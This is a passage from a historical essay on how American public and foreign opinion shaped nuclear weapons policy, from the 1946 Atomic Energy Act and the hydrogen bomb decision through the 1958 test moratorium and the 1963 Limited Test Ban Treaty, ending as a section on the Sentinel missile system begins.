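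The day after that, the radio commentator Drew Pearson reported that there was a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk, had left the Soviet embassy in Ottawa the previous September with documents exposing the ring, but the Canadian government had kept it quiet. Within weeks of the broadcast, Canadian police detained a group of suspects, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May confessed to passing atomic information to the Soviets. The news helped those who wanted a stricter law. Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine* identifies Groves as the possible source of a Washington columnist's report that the Russians were after atomic secrets. The same notes say that Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop, at a time when some scientists were trying to head off suspicion.

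In March, Vandenberg proposed an amendment that would have let a military board review the commission's decisions, and McMahon's committee accepted it. The federation and its allies organised a letter-writing campaign, and the committee received many letters, most of them against the amendment. Vandenberg then settled for a weaker version, in which a Military Liaison Committee would advise the commission on defence matters and could take disagreements to higher officials, but would have no control over operations. Such letters show how strongly an organised minority feels but are weak evidence of what the majority thinks. Vandenberg still had reason to pay attention to them, because he was up for re-election that November.

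The scientists had much less success on secrecy. They insisted that there was no secret to guard, but Time's *All Over Again* shows senators agreeing that the United States should keep the secret and arguing only about whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The senators already favoured secrecy, so the spy case pushed them further in that direction. They rewrote a section of McMahon's bill called "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, defended the original version. According to the encyclopedia entry *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, she argued that America's advantage in weapons could only be temporary, while freer research could prolong its lead in science.

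The final text created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the commission chose to release. Lawyers later called such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if no official has ever seen it. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States could face execution, a harsher penalty than the ten-year sentence that had helped prompt the scientists' campaign.

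The Senate approved the bill on 1 June. The House version put one military representative on the commission, but senators led by Vandenberg rejected this and, as Time reported, the House backed down. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, five days short of a year after Hiroshima.

The campaign had won a commission of five civilians, which took over the Army's plants and laboratories in January 1947 under its first chairman, David Lilienthal. The commission continued to make bombs, and its official history, *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes an "inexorable shift" in its aims from the peaceful atom towards weapons. By the end of 1952 it had an arsenal and a much larger set of factories than it had inherited. Civilian control also did not mean that civilians decided how many weapons the country needed. As he left office, Lilienthal complained that the commission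 had never received information to support the requirements the military sent to the president.

The public heard more about medicine and electricity. Boyer describes the commission's booklets, films and travelling exhibits, and a month-long show in New York's Central Park in the summer of 1948. That year, 61% of college-educated Americans told Gallup that atomic energy would do more good than harm in the long run. Civilian control looks like a case of displacement, because weapons production moved from a military agency to a civilian one and then grew. But it is only a partial failure, because most of the scientists had campaigned against Army control, not the bomb itself.

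### The secret debate over the Super

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and American aircraft picked up the radioactive traces. Truman was at first inclined to say nothing. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), Lilienthal and other advisers persuaded him that the Soviets would probably announce the test anyway, and he told the country on 23 September.

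Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, thought the country should respond with a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, which would release energy by fusing hydrogen atoms. Its supporters expected it to be far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, but nobody yet knew how to make one.

The Act had given the commission a General Advisory Committee of outside experts, chaired by Oppenheimer. It met from 28 to 30 October and unanimously advised against a crash programme. Its members argued that the effort might fail and would take resources from ordinary atomic bombs at a bad time. They also thought hydrogen bombs would endanger the United States more than the Soviet Union, because so many Americans lived in large coastal cities. Some of their objections were moral, since a weapon of that size might be useful only for genocide. Fermi and the physicist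 Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other nations to renounce it. The advice was unanimous partly because Glenn Seaborg was away in Sweden. He had written beforehand that he would need to hear good arguments before he could recommend against the weapon.

The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the Super at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control and to build the weapon if that failed. In a joint report, which Lilienthal took to Truman on 9 November, the commissioners predicted that public discussion would soon be unavoidable and called it desirable.

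Galison and Bernstein, historians of the decision, list some of the questions at stake, including whether the hydrogen bomb could be built at all, whether the country could in good conscience build a device meant for use against civilian populations, and whether it could morally refuse to, given its view of Stalin. A small group debated these questions in secret, and both sides made claims about the public without being able to ask it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Americans expected their government to develop the most effective weapons it could. Hartley Rowe, an engineer on the advisory committee, predicted that the hydrogen bomb would lull Americans into a false sense of security.

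Congress had more access than during the war, when seven members knew about the bomb. The Act had created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". But the Joint Committee used its access to press for the Super. McMahon, the senator behind civilian control, now chaired the committee and said the advisers' report made him sick. In a 5,000-word letter, he told Truman that if Russia got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". He also urged the president to take the question to the people.

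### The leak

The public found out about the superbomb from a senator who was defending secrecy. On 1 November, Edwin Johnson, who had co-sponsored the May-Johnson bill and was by then a member of the Joint Committee, appeared on *Court of Current Issues*, a television debate staged as a trial. The topic was whether the atomic programme was too secret, and Johnson said it was not. He complained that scientists had a yen to tell everything they knew. As an example of what they might give away, he said they had been trying to make a superbomb with a thousand times the effect of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Wellerstein has considered whether Johnson revealed this deliberately, but thinks the transcript reads like a rambling attempt to win an argument.

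Hardly anyone noticed for more than two weeks. Then the *Washington Post* obtained a transcript and put the story on its front page on 18 November. Lilienthal saw Truman that day and found him "mad as hops". The president asked a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him on the Super. Eight days later, he told McMahon and the attorney general to stop the leaks.

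Wellerstein dates the start of the public debate to the *Post* article. Hewlett and Duncan think Truman's quick action kept it from becoming a public issue until January, when Pearson discussed it on the radio and James Reston wrote about it on the front page of the *New York Times*. The later date seems closer to what most people experienced, since *Time* described the earlier stories as gossip in Washington's corridors. It also makes the public phase extremely short, since Reston's article appeared on 17 January 1950 and Truman announced his decision on the 31st.

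During those two weeks, the public heard much more from supporters of the bomb than from opponents. The advisory committee's report was still secret and its members had to keep silent, while supporters could speak freely. On 27 January two senior members of the congressional armed services committees endorsed the bomb. That evening the Nobel prize-winning chemist Harold Urey, who had fought the May-Johnson bill, told a New York audience that the country should build it. Time wrote that the people watching Truman's decision "seemed remarkably in agreement" that they wanted the weapon.

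Wellerstein also describes the general public as extremely favourable, though he cites no poll. Support for building the weapon would not have meant support for dropping it. In August 1950, with American troops retreating in Korea, Gallup found 60% against using the atomic bomb there and 28% in favour. By late 1951, according to Boyer, slightly more than half approved of using it on "military targets". These questions were about a different bomb and were asked after a war had begun, so the answers cannot show what people thought of the Super in January 1950.

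### Why Truman went ahead

The special committee met on the morning of 31 January and went to the White House at about half past twelve for a meeting with Truman that lasted less than ten minutes. Truman told its members that the United States should never use such weapons, but that Russian behaviour left no choice but to make them. When Lilienthal began to explain his objections, Truman interrupted him. He said that a quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not made his unfortunate remark, but that people were now so excited that he had to go ahead.

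Truman therefore gave, one after the other, both of the explanations that historians still weigh. Other private remarks also point to political pressure. That morning, Acheson had said that Congress was pressing so hard that they could not defer the decision, and Louis Johnson had said that they had to protect the president. Reluctant admissions like these, recorded at the time, are good evidence of influence. But Truman was talking to a departing adviser whose advice he was about to reject, and blaming someone else would have been natural.

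The order of events favours the Soviet test and military pressure as explanations for the decision. Teller and Strauss began their campaign for the hydrogen bomb within weeks of the test, before Johnson's broadcast. In November, the Joint Chiefs told the secretary of defence that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets alone to have the weapon. Acheson's staff weighed the scientists' objections carefully and still recommended finding out whether it would work.

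Much of the congressional pressure did not come from voters either. A delegation from the Joint Committee had heard about the Super from Teller at Los Alamos in late October, and McMahon met Teller in Washington on 2 November. These legislators would have demanded the weapon even if Johnson had never gone on television. Without the leak, Truman would very probably have made the same choice, perhaps some weeks or months later.

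Publicity seems to have mattered more for the timing and for what he had to give up. Lilienthal wanted the government to reconsider its reliance on weapons of mass destruction before it committed to a larger weapon. Acheson disagreed with little of this but thought Congress would not wait. The government ordered a broad review of its strategy only when it made the decision.

Disclosure can speed up a weapon's development, because once people know the weapon may be possible, a president who pauses to think appears to be letting the enemy get ahead. The leak revealed how powerful the Super would be, which was the most frightening fact about it, while the case against building it stayed secret. If the advisers' report had also been disclosed, the debate might have been different, though the Soviet test would still have influenced it strongly.

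The leak probably sped up the decision more than it sped up the bomb itself. Smyth told the Joint Committee in January that three months of debate had not seriously delayed work at Los Alamos. The main obstacle was scientific, and the laboratory did not find the ideas for a workable weapon until early 1951.

### Protest after the announcement

In his public statement, Truman said only that the commission would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a secret version, he also ordered officials to release nothing more about it without his approval.

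Doubters now spoke up. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950) collected their statements two weeks later. Twelve prominent physicists, including Hans Bethe, asked the government to promise never to use a hydrogen bomb first. Albert Einstein warned on television that radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere could end life on earth. The federation wanted a new high-level commission to re-examine atomic policy. Even McMahon proposed spending $50 billion over five years on world peace and development.

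Acheson replied that he would not know where to find qualified people who were not already working on the subject for the government. Truman said he saw no need for a new commission and no use in "getting all steamed up". The federation's newsletter reported that discussion then slackened.

The scientists had far fewer ways to influence the decision in 1950 than in 1945. In 1945, the administration needed Congress to pass a bill, so opponents could speak at hearings and try to delay the vote. In 1950, the president acted by directive, and the congressional committee responsible for atomic energy agreed with him.

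The discovery of a spy soon sped up the programme again. On 2 February, the commissioners learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had discussed the Super at Los Alamos during the war, had spied for the Soviet Union. Two generals concluded that what he knew could have helped the Soviets considerably, and on 24 February Louis Johnson asked for an all-out programme. Truman approved one in March. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Fuchs case influenced this second directive and, less certainly, the first. The physicists' appeal for a promise of no first use did not change either directive.

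## Nuclear testing and the test ban, 1954–1963

Officials first argued about the hydrogen bomb in secret, but nobody could develop it entirely in secret, because its designers had to set bombs off to find out whether they worked. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified records (Burr and Montford, 2003). The three governments could hide what they learned from these explosions but not the fallout, because anyone with suitable instruments could measure the radioactive debris that winds carried across borders and rain washed onto farmland.

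Protesters wanted the tests to stop. They got a pause in 1958 and a treaty in 1963, which ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The United States went on testing underground for almost thirty years. The pause and the treaty look like the public's greatest success in the early nuclear age, though historians disagree about how much the public did to bring them about.

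### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it administered for the United Nations. The designers of the test, Castle Bravo, expected a yield of 8 megatons (million tons of TNT), but the bomb yielded 15, about a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. In May, military analysts calculated that the fallout had made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

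Fallout reached 236 Marshall Islanders on nearby atolls. American forces evacuated them, but many later developed illnesses linked to radiation, including leukaemia and other cancers (Wittner, 2008, *Why Today's Peace Activists Should Not Be Discouraged*). Ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 85 miles from the test site and outside the declared danger zone. The crew were ill when they reached port two weeks later, and one died that September.

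The secret phase therefore lasted about two weeks. Japanese scientists analysed the ash that the fishermen had brought home. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1944, used their measurements to infer roughly how the bomb worked.

The Atomic Energy Commission did not publish an account of fallout until February 1955, almost a year after the test. The account assured Americans that testing posed little danger to their health, but it came out just as a new series of tests began in Nevada, and it added to the alarm. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago that year. By 1959 strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk (Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). The commission attacked its critics in public while its own studies raised questions about strontium in food. Officials had been able to keep such doubts inside the project during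 the war, but now university laboratories could test milk themselves.

### The Baby Tooth Survey

Strontium-90 resembles calcium chemically, so children's bodies build it into their bones and teeth. Researchers could not take bone from healthy children, but they could collect the baby teeth that children shed. In December 1958 the Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, began collecting these teeth with help from the dental schools at Washington University and Saint Louis University. The physician Louise Reiss directed the project.

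Parents sent in each tooth with a card giving the child's date and place of birth and details of early diet, and the child received a badge. Researchers sorted the teeth by type and year of birth, ground them up in batches and measured the strontium-90. A baby tooth forms before birth and in the months after, so its strontium reflects what mother and baby absorbed then. Researchers could therefore compare birth years to see how exposure changed. The survey had collected about 300,000 teeth when it ended in 1970.

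Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. They showed strontium-90 levels rising steadily in children born in the early 1950s. A later analysis found about 50 times as much in children born in 1963 as in those born before large-scale testing began.

That last figure cannot have been a reason for the treaty, though people often cite it as one, because a child born in 1963 would not lose a tooth until about 1969. Parents and politicians at the time knew only of the smaller rise. The teeth also came from volunteers, mostly in one region, and the survey measured exposure rather than disease. But it gave tens of thousands of families a part in checking the government's assurances, which may have mattered as much politically as the results.

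### Governments, candidates and protesters

Foreign governments were among the first to press for a halt to testing. On 2 April 1954 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a moratorium. President Eisenhower's administration briefly considered one, but it wanted to keep its technical lead over the Soviet Union and saw no way to enforce a ban. Eisenhower was already worried about how the United States looked, and in May he told the National Security Council, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

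Surveys abroad gave him good reason to worry. Wittner reports that in 1957 and 1958, 89% of Japanese respondents wanted a worldwide ban on testing and making nuclear weapons, and 76% of Britons backed an agreement to end tests. In New Delhi, 90% thought the United States should stop testing unilaterally. Foreign opinion mattered because Washington needed bases in some of these countries and the support of others at the United Nations.

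Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for US president, proposed a halt to hydrogen bomb tests in April 1956 and campaigned on it regularly that October. Eisenhower answered that a unilateral announcement would be foolish. Steiner's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* shows that Eisenhower's own State Department had recommended something very similar on 31 August. Robert Murphy, a senior official there, had proposed a one-year halt to large tests and enclosed a draft announcement that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had approved. The United States would have given up almost nothing, since it planned no Pacific tests for well over a year.

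Steiner concludes that Eisenhower rejected Murphy's proposed halt to testing because he would not champion something Stevenson had proposed first, and that Eisenhower would probably have announced the halt otherwise. No document records the rejection. Steiner infers it partly because officials who knew about the proposal did not mention it at a White House meeting on disarmament on 11 September, six days after Stevenson had returned to the subject. If he is right, Stevenson's election campaign delayed the measure it was promoting. But the delay mattered little, because Murphy's halt was mainly a propaganda move and left the government free to test when it was next ready.

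Graham thinks the election helped in the longer run, because the administration read the results correctly and moved towards a negotiated ban in 1957. The two accounts are compatible, because Eisenhower had little to gain from agreeing with Stevenson in October and risked much less by doing so after he had beaten him. In a Minnesota poll at the time of the vote, only 17% said testing was a major election issue for them personally.

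Scientists had more public information to argue from than in 1950, when the case against the hydrogen bomb had stayed in a classified report. The chemist Linus Pauling collected signatures from more than 9,000 scientists in over 40 countries on a petition for an international agreement to stop testing, and presented it to the United Nations in January 1958. The next month he debated Edward Teller on a San Francisco television station. Teller argued that nobody had proved fallout dangerous and that continued testing helped prevent nuclear war, a far worse danger. In print he had compared the risk from worldwide fallout to that of being one ounce overweight, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

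Neither man could settle the argument, since cancers take years to appear and have many causes. In 2001, federal researchers tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Pauling could still argue his case publicly without secret information, so the government could not suppress it by classifying a document and tried other means. The FBI investigated him closely, and the State Department denied him a passport for a time.

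The largest organisation was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE). It announced itself in November 1957 with a large advertisement in the *New York Times* and grew to about 150 chapters. SANE relied on famous supporters, careful statements and access to sympathetic politicians. In May 1960 thousands filled Madison Square Garden for its rally, and 5,000 then marched to the United Nations. That year Senator Thomas Dodd accused it of harbouring communists. Its leaders responded by barring communists from membership, and Pauling and other directors resigned.

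Some activists had already grown tired of SANE's caution. Women Strike for Peace began around Washington in 1961, worked through local networks, and soon organised demonstrations by 50,000 women in 60 cities. By then both superpowers had resumed testing.

### What Americans told the pollsters

Most Americans wanted the United States to stop nuclear testing only if the Soviet Union stopped too. Graham, who examined 42 national surveys on the subject, argues that earlier scholars thought opinion was volatile because they had combined answers about stopping alone with answers about both countries stopping.

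| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April 1954 | Whether to "call off the rest of the tests" planned for the hydrogen bomb | 71% would go ahead |
| Gallup, April 1957 | Whether to stop if "all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop" | 63% would stop |
| Minnesota, May 1958 | Whether to hold or cancel that year's Pacific tests, after a Soviet proposal that all nations stop | 62% would hold them, 24% would cancel |
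| National, late 1959 | Whether to continue the moratorium then in force | 77% would continue it |
| Minnesota, September 1961 | Whether to resume testing, after the Soviet Union had done so | 89% in favour |

Support for stopping tests was lower when Gallup's question did not mention the Soviet Union. In October 1956 most people rejected the view that the country should "call off Hydrogen Bomb tests for the present". In April 1958 most still wanted tests to continue when asked whether the United States should "stop making tests with nuclear weapons and H-bombs". Across all the surveys from 1946 to 1963 that asked about continued testing, Graham found that an average of 60% supported it and 28% opposed it.

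Fear of fallout did little to change this. The share of people who could explain what fallout was rose from 17% in 1955 to 56% in 1961, the largest gain in knowledge that Graham found on any nuclear subject. In April 1957, 52% thought fallout was a real danger. Many of them evidently believed, as Teller argued, that falling behind the Soviet Union would be more dangerous.

Nuclear testing also had low salience. When interviewers asked people to name the most important problem or election issue without suggesting answers, between 1% and 5% mentioned testing. When interviewers raised the topic themselves, about a third on average expressed strong interest. But in 1959, according to Boyer, 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. Testing may have drawn attention partly because it was the part of this broader threat that people encountered directly,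 through fallout in their milk.

Graham blames the activists for misreading the public. He argues that their focus on fallout and an immediate halt to testing hid the strong support for an agreement with Moscow, and that President Kennedy learned of that support only after he had decided to settle for a limited treaty. The criticism is fair with respect to American voters, but he overlooks the protesters' effect on foreign opinion, which officials mentioned far more often than they mentioned Gallup polls.

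### The moratorium of 1958

Lewis Strauss, who had pushed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and now chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to test every new design as soon as it was ready, and the Pentagon agreed. Eisenhower himself was interested in stopping the tests but reluctant to overrule Strauss and the Pentagon. In June 1957 he told Edward Teller and other weapons scientists that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms", and he spoke of divided opinion at home as well as hostility abroad.

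In January 1958 Eisenhower approved a study of what the United States would lose if it stopped testing. The request appears in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958). The committee advised the White House, and its standing had risen after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The physicist Hans Bethe led the study. His group reported in March that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of the year, and that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could detect violations of a ban, except for small explosions. The report gave Eisenhower his first expert grounds to doubt what Strauss and Teller were telling him.

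Dulles had learned from the CIA that the Soviet Union was about to announce a halt to testing. On 23 and 24 March he urged his colleagues to act first by promising to stop after that year's tests. He told them, "I feel desperately the need for some important gesture" to affect world opinion. Strauss and the Defense Department fought the idea, and Eisenhower did not act. Testing was "not evil", Eisenhower said, "but the fact is that people have been brought to believe that it is."

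The Soviets made their announcement on 31 March, just after finishing a long series of tests and shortly before the Americans were due to begin one. A month later a panel of outside advisers told Dulles that the slight military gains from continued testing would not make up for the "moral isolation of the United States". Dulles feared losing allies as important as Japan, West Germany and Britain. Eisenhower telephoned him the next morning to agree.

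That summer, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions of one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) or more, and 90% of underground explosions of five kilotons or more. On 22 August, the day after they finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries hurried through more tests before the deadline, and the American total for 1958 reached 77.

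Ten days before the announcement, Eisenhower heard Teller report enthusiastically on the latest bombs. He replied that they were tremendously powerful, but that world opinion had more power to push the United States towards particular policies. Wittner sees this as a victory for the peace movement. The remark is certainly good evidence that world opinion influenced Eisenhower, since he made it in private to people who did not want to hear it.

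The evidence has two limits. First, Eisenhower already leaned towards a halt, so world opinion may have given him an argument against his own officials as much as it changed his mind. He also gave a reason of his own when he told Strauss that month that the commission's policy offered nothing except "an arms race into the indefinite future". Second, the opinion that moved him was largely foreign, while American opinion, as measured by polls, would have let him go on testing. The influence came mostly from the citizens of other countries through their governments, and from the Soviet Union's public offer, a pattern that resembles the foreign route Knopf describes.

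Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, and his science advisers probably convinced him that he could. Foreign anger over the tests had been intense since 1954, but he kept testing for four years. He acted within months of their advising him that a halt would preserve the American lead and that monitors could detect most cheating. Without the anger, though, he would have had less reason to ask for their advice.

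### Why the moratorium failed

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and soon reached an impasse over underground tests. An underground explosion releases little or no fallout if the earth contains it, so outsiders have to detect it by its tremors, which can look like those of a small earthquake. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union regarded the inspectors as spies.

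American data from late 1958 seemed to show that the problem was worse than the Geneva experts had thought. But the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests had badly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists rightly disputed its figures, and some Air Force scientists had their own doubts. The work was so highly classified that the error went uncorrected for several years, as Burr and Montford explain. Citizens had been able to check official assurances about fallout by testing teeth and milk, but they had no comparable way to check the earthquake estimates, which now shaped the negotiations more than fallout did.

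Other experts devised ways to cheat on a test ban. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, calculated that an explosion inside a huge cavern would send out much weaker tremors. In theory, this could shrink the signal by a factor of 200, making a 100-kiloton explosion look like one of half a kiloton. Hiding even 10 kilotons would require a cavern of about a million cubic metres. The scheme was barely practical, but Eisenhower concluded in July 1959 that nobody could police underground tests.

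Fear of world opinion prolonged the moratorium. In January 1959 John McCone, Strauss's successor, proposed banning only atmospheric tests. Dulles told him this was politically impossible because the Soviets could break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. At the end of the year Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing, but he did not resume it. In March 1960, against the advice of the commission and the Pentagon, he accepted a further pause on small underground tests. An agreement seemed close that spring, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit meant to settle the remaining points collapsed.

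Kennedy inherited the talks and a growing demand for new tests. In August 1961 he told his advisers that the country "should clearly resume testing fairly soon", but that the reaction at the United Nations was a serious problem. Most Americans favoured resumption by early that summer, but he waited because foreign opinion was against it.

The Soviet Union solved the problem for Kennedy on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, when it exploded the first of a new series of bombs. After the third explosion, Kennedy ordered American underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked Stevenson, by then his ambassador to the United Nations. "They had spit in our eye three times." On 30 October the Soviets set off a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever, although the General Assembly had passed a resolution urging them not to. World opinion had much less effect on the Soviet government,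 which did not depend on allies who could leave.

Kennedy took longer to approve atmospheric tests, as the public did to support them. In November 1961 more people opposed them than supported them, but by March 1962 a clear majority was in favour. Kennedy authorised a new series that began on 25 April. He was still thinking about appearances, and when he learned that one explosion in Nevada might produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph, he asked for it to come at the end of the series.

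The moratorium lasted nearly three years and depended on promises that any party could withdraw. Even before the Soviet Union resumed testing, most Americans were willing to have the United States do so.

### The treaty of 1963

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The crisis made both leaders keener on a test ban agreement, but they still disagreed about inspections. By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would allow two or three. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would not raise their offer. Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number would have been enough to secure an agreement.

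Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chairman of the protest group SANE, helped restart the talks. He met Khrushchev secretly several times from 1962 onwards to get past the dispute over inspections. He also influenced Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963, which used some of Cousins's phrases. Kennedy called for an easing of the Cold War, announced new talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others refrained. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt.

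On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests. He had turned down such a treaty when the United States suggested it in 1959, 1961 and 1962. The treaty needed no inspectors because countries could detect the banned explosions from outside each other's borders, using air sampling and other methods. Negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

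Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it, so he won their support by promising a vigorous underground test programme, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of other countries. One of his advisers later called this a "high price". The White House also worked to build public support, and lobbied doubtful Republicans to keep the treaty from becoming a partisan issue, as a test ban had in 1956.

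Senators needed assurance that the treaty would not weaken the country. In the debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a supporter told a colleague that it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty" and would not restrict the use of weapons in war. He also read out a Soviet statement that the treaty allowed underground tests and larger stockpiles. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

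By then, the public strongly supported the treaty. In August, 78% of Minnesotans thought it would strengthen world peace. In a Harris survey, about one voter in six opposed any agreement, while 26% approved with conditions, such as inspections or proof that Russia would keep its word. The White House campaign no doubt helped, but public support predated it, since 63% had favoured a mutual halt six years earlier.

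The response time was about nine years and seven months, from the Bravo test to the treaty's entry into force in October 1963. If the moratorium counts as the first real change, the response time was four years and eight months, but the moratorium was voluntary and broke down.

### Dividing the credit

Wittner credits the treaty to years of public protest. His account is most persuasive in explaining why the negotiations were about testing. Strauss, Teller and the Joint Chiefs never wanted to discuss a test ban. Dulles wrote as early as June 1955 that the United States could not resist the pressure to limit arms without losing its allies' good will "and the support of a large part of our own people". Officials in both Republican and Democratic administrations repeated this worry for eight years. It is hard to see why the superpowers would have agreed to limit testing first, rather than the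 number of bombs or missiles, without the outcry over fallout.

Protest explains the date of the treaty much less well. The American position on a limited ban hardly changed between August 1962 and July 1963, and it was the Soviet Union that gave way. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China and could use the treaty to isolate it. He also wanted to discourage West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Arms Control Wonk adds that he was ready to agree once his scientists had shown that they could improve their designs with underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both sides. Khrushchev did mention world opinion to the negotiators, and thought that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater would satisfy it, but Soviet citizens could not vote him out of office.

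Kennedy also had strategic aims. He feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and thought a treaty might put pressure on China. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, advised that a ban would help the United States because it was already ahead. These were good reasons to sign even without public protest. But they had existed in some form since 1958, and opponents inside the government had answered them each time. Public concern helped keep a ban on the agenda through the failures between 1958 and 1963.

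The treaty's scope is perhaps the clearest sign of the public's influence. It banned the tests that spread fallout and that other countries could detect, but exempted underground tests, which usually released little fallout and were hard to detect. Distrust over inspections explains the exemption. But the partial ban was also enough to end most of the protest, so governments had little reason to keep working on a full one.

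### Testing goes underground

The restricted activity continued in another place. The US government's own figures, which leave out joint tests with Britain, show how completely it moved:

| Period | Atmospheric and underwater | Underground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 172 | 22 | 194 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 43 | 110 | 153 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 683 | 683 |

About two-thirds of all American tests took place after the treaty. Boyer notes that the country held more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before. The official counts are 229 for 1964–1968 and 183 for 1958–1962. Because the earlier period includes the moratorium, a fairer comparison is with the years of regular testing from 1951 to 1958, which averaged between 23 and 24 tests a year. The average from 1964 to 1968 was about 46.

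Some of the later explosions were 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Until 1993, the government also kept ships, aircraft and laboratories ready to resume atmospheric testing, at a cost of at least $1.6 billion. France and China never signed the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, with China continuing until 1980.

The treaty still ended the largest sources of new fallout, and so largely met the demand of most parents, who wanted to stop children from absorbing strontium-90. The physicist Bernard Feld later called it an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". People who saw the treaty as a first step towards disarmament could no longer rely on fear of fallout to bring people into the streets.

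The movement shrank quickly. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles on nuclear weapons. By 1965 the share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen from 64% to 16%.

Boyer gives five reasons why activism against nuclear weapons faded after 1963. Treaties and better relations with Moscow made the danger seem smaller. With the tests underground, people no longer saw mushroom clouds on the news or read about fallout in milk, and the weapons came to seem abstract. Officials and the press promoted a "peaceful atom" that would supply cheap power and medical wonders. Nuclear strategy became a specialised field, whose experts offered the comforting theory that each side's ability to destroy the other would keep both from attacking. Finally, the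 Vietnam War absorbed the attention of activists and journalists. Boyer also considers the theory that people numb themselves to a threat too terrible to think about, but objects that it cannot explain why people were so active before 1963.

Vietnam probably did the most to keep the movement weak. At a SANE board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament came ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to the war and related matters, and in 1969 the organisation dropped "Nuclear" from its name. The United States carried out 46 nuclear tests that year, but when Gallup asked Americans the same year for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% the danger of nuclear war. The war cannot explain most of the initial drop, however. Some students had switched to protesting against it by the autumn of 1963, but the major American escalation came only in February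 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union had collapsed. The treaty and the relief that followed it fit the timing better.

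## Missile sites near voters: Sentinel and the MX, 1967–1986

After 1963 few Americans had direct contact with nuclear weapons. That changed in 1968, when Army engineers began surveying land in the suburbs of several large cities for Sentinel, a system to shoot down incoming missiles. A decade later the Air Force wanted a large part of the Nevada and Utah desert for a new missile, the MX. Residents knew about both plans because the government had announced them, and they objected to the location. In both cases the government moved the weapon and then built it in much smaller numbers.

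### Sentinel comes to the suburbs

Sentinel had two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. The long-range Spartan would destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and the faster, short-range Sprint would catch those that got through.

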